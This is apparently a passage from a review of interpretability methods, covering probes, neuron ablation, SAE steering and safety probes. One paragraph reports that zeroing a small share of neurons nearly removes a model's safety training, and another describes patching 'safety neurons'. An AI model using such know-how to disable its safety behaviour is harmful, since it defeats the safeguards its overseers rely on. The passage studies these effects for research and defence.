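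A control task can't rule out spurious correlations. Suppose a probe classifies prompts as harmful when they lack question marks. It will do well on the real labels and badly on random ones, so its selectivity will be high. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, takes high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the target property, but in this example it shows only that they encode punctuation.

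### Removing what a probe can read

The argument by Saurez and colleagues that linearly decoded features lie in fixed subspaces doesn't work in reverse, because a feature can lie in such a subspace without any later layer reading it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested for this by removing a property from the activations and checking whether the model's predictions got worse. They used iterative null-space projection, which removes the direction w of one probe after another:

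h′ = h − (w·h / ‖w‖²) w

They stopped when no linear probe could do better than always guessing the most common class. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

The model was BERT, which predicts a word from the text on both sides of it. The table shows results at its final layer, where its word predictions were about 94% accurate before any removal.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Word accuracy without the property (%) | Word accuracy without random directions (%) |
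|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

The probe could detect where phrases start, but removing that information did not harm the model's performance. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal. The evidence that the model uses a property is strongest for parts of speech, where removing random directions did much less damage than removing the directions the probe found. For grammatical relations, the procedure removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing the same number at random did nearly as much damage.

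The result for phrases also needs care because BERT could see the word it was predicting, which makes the task easy. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, removing information about phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, slightly more than the random control did. They also suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer need them at the end.

Hiding a yes-or-no property from linear probes required removing 36 directions. If a researcher switched off only the few units that a sparse probe reads, most of such a signal would remain.

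### Standards for an intervention

To support the claim that a model uses the selected units, an intervention has to pass several comparisons:

- **Random units.** Changing the selected units should have a larger effect than changing random units from the same layers, ideally ones whose activations change by as much.
- **Correlated units.** The effect should also be larger than for unselected units that carry a similar signal. If it isn't, the model may use the selected units, but the probe hasn't localised the concept.
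- **Other concepts.** The behaviour tied to the concept should change while closely related behaviour stays the same.
- **General ability.** The model should still write fluently and answer unrelated questions.

Published interventions often fail the comparison with random units or omit one of the other comparisons. In Gemma 3, for example, switching off hallucination neurons had little more effect than switching off random ones.

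*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) uses a stricter procedure on models that process both images and text. A linear probe selects about a thousand candidate neurons. The researchers replace each candidate's activation with its average on safe requests, because setting it to zero can produce a state that never occurs in normal use. They do the same to 300 control neurons, drawn from the same layers in the same proportions, and compare the effects. A candidate counts as confirmed only if replacing its activation makes compliance significantly more likely and the direction of the effect agrees with the probe. This is a good comparison with random units, but the controls aren't matched for correlation with the candidates.

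*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) reports that steering with a single SAE latent often disturbs unrelated behaviour and can push the output in different directions in different contexts. It was partly possible to predict which latents would steer with few side effects, but the best predictor varied between models.

Switching off a neuron that a model uses may not change the model's behavior if other neurons have the same effect. Suppose a model refuses a request when the activations of three neurons add up to more than 1, and each neuron has an activation of 2 on harmful prompts and 0 on harmless ones. On a harmful prompt, switching off one neuron leaves a total of 4, and switching off two leaves 2, so the model still refuses. A researcher who tests only the neuron in a 1-sparse probe will find no effect and may wrongly conclude that the model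 doesn't use it.

Now suppose the researcher instead sets that neuron to 2 on a harmless prompt, and the model refuses. Setting either of the other two neurons to 2 would also have made it refuse. An effect therefore shows that a unit can influence the behaviour, but not that it is the only unit that can.

*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) reports a similar case with real latents, in which three latents with nearly perpendicular directions could stand in for one another. Suppressing one left the model's answers intact, but suppressing all three with the same strength reduced its answers on unrelated tasks to placeholder text. The three latents matter jointly, though damage this broad is hard to tie to any one concept. To look for such backups, the study of image-and-text models repeats its probing and patching after each round of confirmed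 neurons, similar to what Gurnee and colleagues proposed for finding redundant neurons with probes.

### Safety neurons

The best-known claim that a small share of neurons controls safe behaviour comes from Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned three models with about 7 billion parameters to follow instructions, then trained each further to avoid harmful answers. Because this training only rescaled neuron activations, each neuron kept its meaning, so they could rank neurons by how much their activations differed between the two versions, without using a sparse probe.

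They then patched the less safe version as it wrote answers, copying in the top neurons' activations from the safer version at every token. Another model scored the answers, giving safer ones lower scores. They report that patching about 20,000 neurons, between 2.9% and 5.7% of the total, recovered over 90% of the safer version's performance. The last column in the table gives the share of the gap between the two versions that patching closed.

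| Model | Test set | Less safe version | After patching | Safer version | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | BeaverTails | −2.4 | −12.0 | −11.8 | 102% |
| Mistral | BeaverTails | −7.6 | −13.3 | −13.5 | 97% |
| Gemma | BeaverTails | −8.2 | −12.6 | −13.6 | 81% |
| Llama 2 | HarmBench | 5.0 | −8.0 | −11.0 | 81% |
| Mistral | HarmBench | 3.7 | −4.3 | −6.1 | 82% |
| Gemma | HarmBench | 1.0 | −8.1 | −11.9 | 71% |

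By this measure, the 90% figure holds for two models on one test set, and the effect is still large everywhere else. Perplexity (a measure of error in predicting text) rose by at most 0.1, so general ability barely changed. The neurons overlapped by more than 95% between training runs with different random seeds.

Patching the same number of random neurons, matched by layer, had no effect. But Chen and colleagues selected the neurons that differ most between the two versions, so patching random neurons changes the model much less. A better control would patch neurons that differ just as much for a reason unrelated to safety.

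The neurons aren't specific to safety either. Chen and colleagues also trained versions of the models to be more helpful, and about 15,000 of the neurons that changed most were also among the safety neurons. When they copied the helpful version's activations of these shared neurons into the safe version of Llama 2, its answers became more helpful but less safe. The words that the top neurons promote don't reveal the neurons' role, since they relate to things like food, conjunctions and closing brackets. A list of 20,000 such neurons is sparse only relative to the size of the model.

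Patching in activations also shows only that these neurons are enough to make the model safer, not that the safer model needs them. Later work switched neurons off instead. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) cites results in which setting 0.2% to 3% of neurons to zero almost eliminated the effect of a model's safety training. It also presents a training method that made four models much more robust to this kind of attack. In those models, removing the safety-related neurons reduced accuracy on harmless tasks more. How much safety depends on a small set of neurons therefore varies with training, and a sparse probe that captures the mechanism in one model may miss most of it in another.

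### Knowledge neurons

Earlier work claimed that two to five neurons can store a fact, such as the capital of Canada, because suppressing them makes the right answer less likely. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied the same search to grammar. The search found one neuron in BERT for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those". It selected the plural neuron for every noun paired with a plural word.

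Niu and colleagues conclude that the plural neuron tracks which words tend to occur together, rather than grammatical number. Suppressing it lowered the probability of other plural words, including "both" and "several", but also of "scattered", which English allows with singular nouns ("scattered rioting") as well as plural ones ("scattered showers").

The effect was also too weak to change most answers. If the probability of "these" falls from 0.8 to 0.6 and that of "this" rises from 0.1 to 0.3, the neuron has an influence, but the model's answer is still "these". Suppressing the neurons changed at most 5.2% of BERT's answers on these grammar tests. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite success rates between 1.7% and 47.9%.

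They also tested ROME, which edits a model's weights instead of its activations. It changed the target answer almost every time, but the change didn't carry over to equivalent statements. After an edit that made GPT-2 XL name Rome as the capital of Canada, the model still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". An intervention can therefore work on the prompt used to design it without changing the model's more general knowledge.

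Niu and colleagues argue that these neurons don't store knowledge at all. But the evidence is equally consistent with the model using these neurons along with many others. Arora and colleagues needed about 200 neurons to reproduce subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, so one or two neurons may be a real but small part of the mechanism.

### Do the best detectors steer best?

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared detection and steering for the same 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models. To steer a model, they added a multiple of a method's direction to the residual stream while the model generated text. A judge model gave the text separate scores from 0 to 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so it is zero if any of them is zero.

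| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between class means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Dense linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE latent with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent with the best AUROC on labelled data | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| ReFT-r1, trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

Choosing the latent by AUROC greatly improved detection but made steering slightly worse. The two dense directions at the top detect the concept equally well, but the mean difference steers more than twice as well as the probe. Haufe and colleagues' distinction between weights and patterns probably explains part of this gap. A probe's direction can include units that only cancel noise and have nothing to do with the concept, and steering along that direction changes those units too.

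*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) reports that some latents mostly respond to patterns in the input, others mostly influence the output, and few do both well. A latent in layer 8 of Gemma 2 was active on the word "primary", but amplifying it strongly only made the model repeat "school". A latent in layer 22 made the model write about hair, even though none of the words that activated it were among the words it promoted. Input latents were most common in the first half of the model and output latents in the last third.

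Arad and colleagues gave each latent an output score, based on how much amplifying it raises the probability of the words it should promote. In the 9-billion-parameter model, keeping only latents with a score of at least 0.1 raised the steering score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. They describe a two- to threefold improvement, but they compare against the figures in *AxBench*, which were lower than their own unfiltered results. Filtering also drops the concepts whose latents steer badly, while the published scores for other methods cover all the concepts.

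In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) matched latents to the tags on Stack Exchange posts, filtered them by output score and chose a steering strength for each one. These latents steered almost as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains relatively few parameters, but less well than prompting. Latents selected for detection alone also had a surprisingly strong effect on their labelled concepts. Latents that detect a concept well can therefore steer well too, but selecting for detection doesn't reliably find the best latents for steering. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) similarly found that picking the latents with the highest statistical scores was not the best way to choose latents for steering.

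Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that observation generally can't settle the matter. Suppose x₂ is zero on every prompt in a dataset. A model that outputs x₁ and one that outputs x₁ + 5x₂ then behave identically, and any ranking of units based on their activations and outputs will be the same for both. Increasing x₂ changes the output of only one of them. To predict an intervention, one needs the model's gradient:

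α = average over prompts of Δ · ∇F

where Δ is the change to the activations and ∇F is how sensitive the output F is to each of them.

They tested this by switching off individual latents in four combinations of model and SAE. Among latents that had any effect, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the effect in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with 17% to 35% for a linear probe. The probe probably scored below 50% because it often predicted no change. It read only the final token, so it couldn't account for latents that were active on earlier tokens.

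For example, given the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Switching off the latent that ranked first in an observational test barely changed this probability, while switching off the one that ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403.

A model may use a latent even if steering with it works poorly. For example, an early latent for "primary" could help the model interpret a sentence without making it more likely to write the word. Steering also pushes activations beyond their usual range. Removing a latent or replacing it with a normal value is a better test of whether the model uses it on ordinary prompts.

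### Harmful requests and harmful answers

A probe can also read information that the model uses and still predict the wrong outcome. *Latent Safety Probes* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) separates detecting a harmful request from predicting a harmful answer. In one example, a user asked Llama 3.1 8B for a graphic description of domestic violence and the model refused. A probe for harmful requests correctly gave the prompt a high score (0.998), and a probe for unsafe answers correctly gave it a low one (0.069).

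The study's main probes are all dense. It covers four families of chat models and five scenarios, including jailbreaks, persona changes and prompts that mix languages. Of its eleven checks, eight concern prediction, two concern causal claims and one concerns deliberate changes to the activations.

In the scenario that varied whether a prompt looked like a test, Li and colleagues compared their probes with safety judges, models trained to recognise harmful content. The probes beat the best judge by 0.018 in AUROC at detecting harmful requests but trailed by 0.010 at predicting unsafe answers. These differences are small, and the researchers chose the best probes and judges after seeing the results. The choice of comparison mattered much more, since the probes beat a simple search for refusal phrases by 0.385.

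The original data was also flawed, because item numbers in the prompts correlated with the labels and the same requests appeared in both training and test data. Li and colleagues fixed these problems in a separate study, where they trained a new L2-regularised probe directly on whether the model's answer was unsafe. Using only activations from the end of the prompt, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.983 in Llama, and 0.973 on harmful requests alone. AUROCs for the other three models were between 0.889 and 0.938. The activations therefore contain information about what the model will do, but a probe has to be trained on that outcome to predict it.

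This still leaves open whether the model uses the direction that the probe reads. Li and colleagues compared three ways to estimate the direction's causal effect on each prompt: steering along a probe direction, a gradient estimate like the one above, and a search for a single direction along which swapping activations changes the output. They required a rank correlation of at least 0.6 between every pair of methods, and none of the four model families met this threshold. The gradient estimates had little correlation with the other two methods (−0.20 to 0.05). Steering and the search agreed better (0.44 to 0.80), but both are linear interventions and could share the same errors.

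Removing the direction left Llama's general abilities within the limits Li and colleagues had set, but Qwen3 failed the check because its accuracy on a set of maths problems fell from 25% to 22%. They didn't run this test on the other two models. So a single intervention on a probe's units could give a clear result that another reasonable method would contradict.
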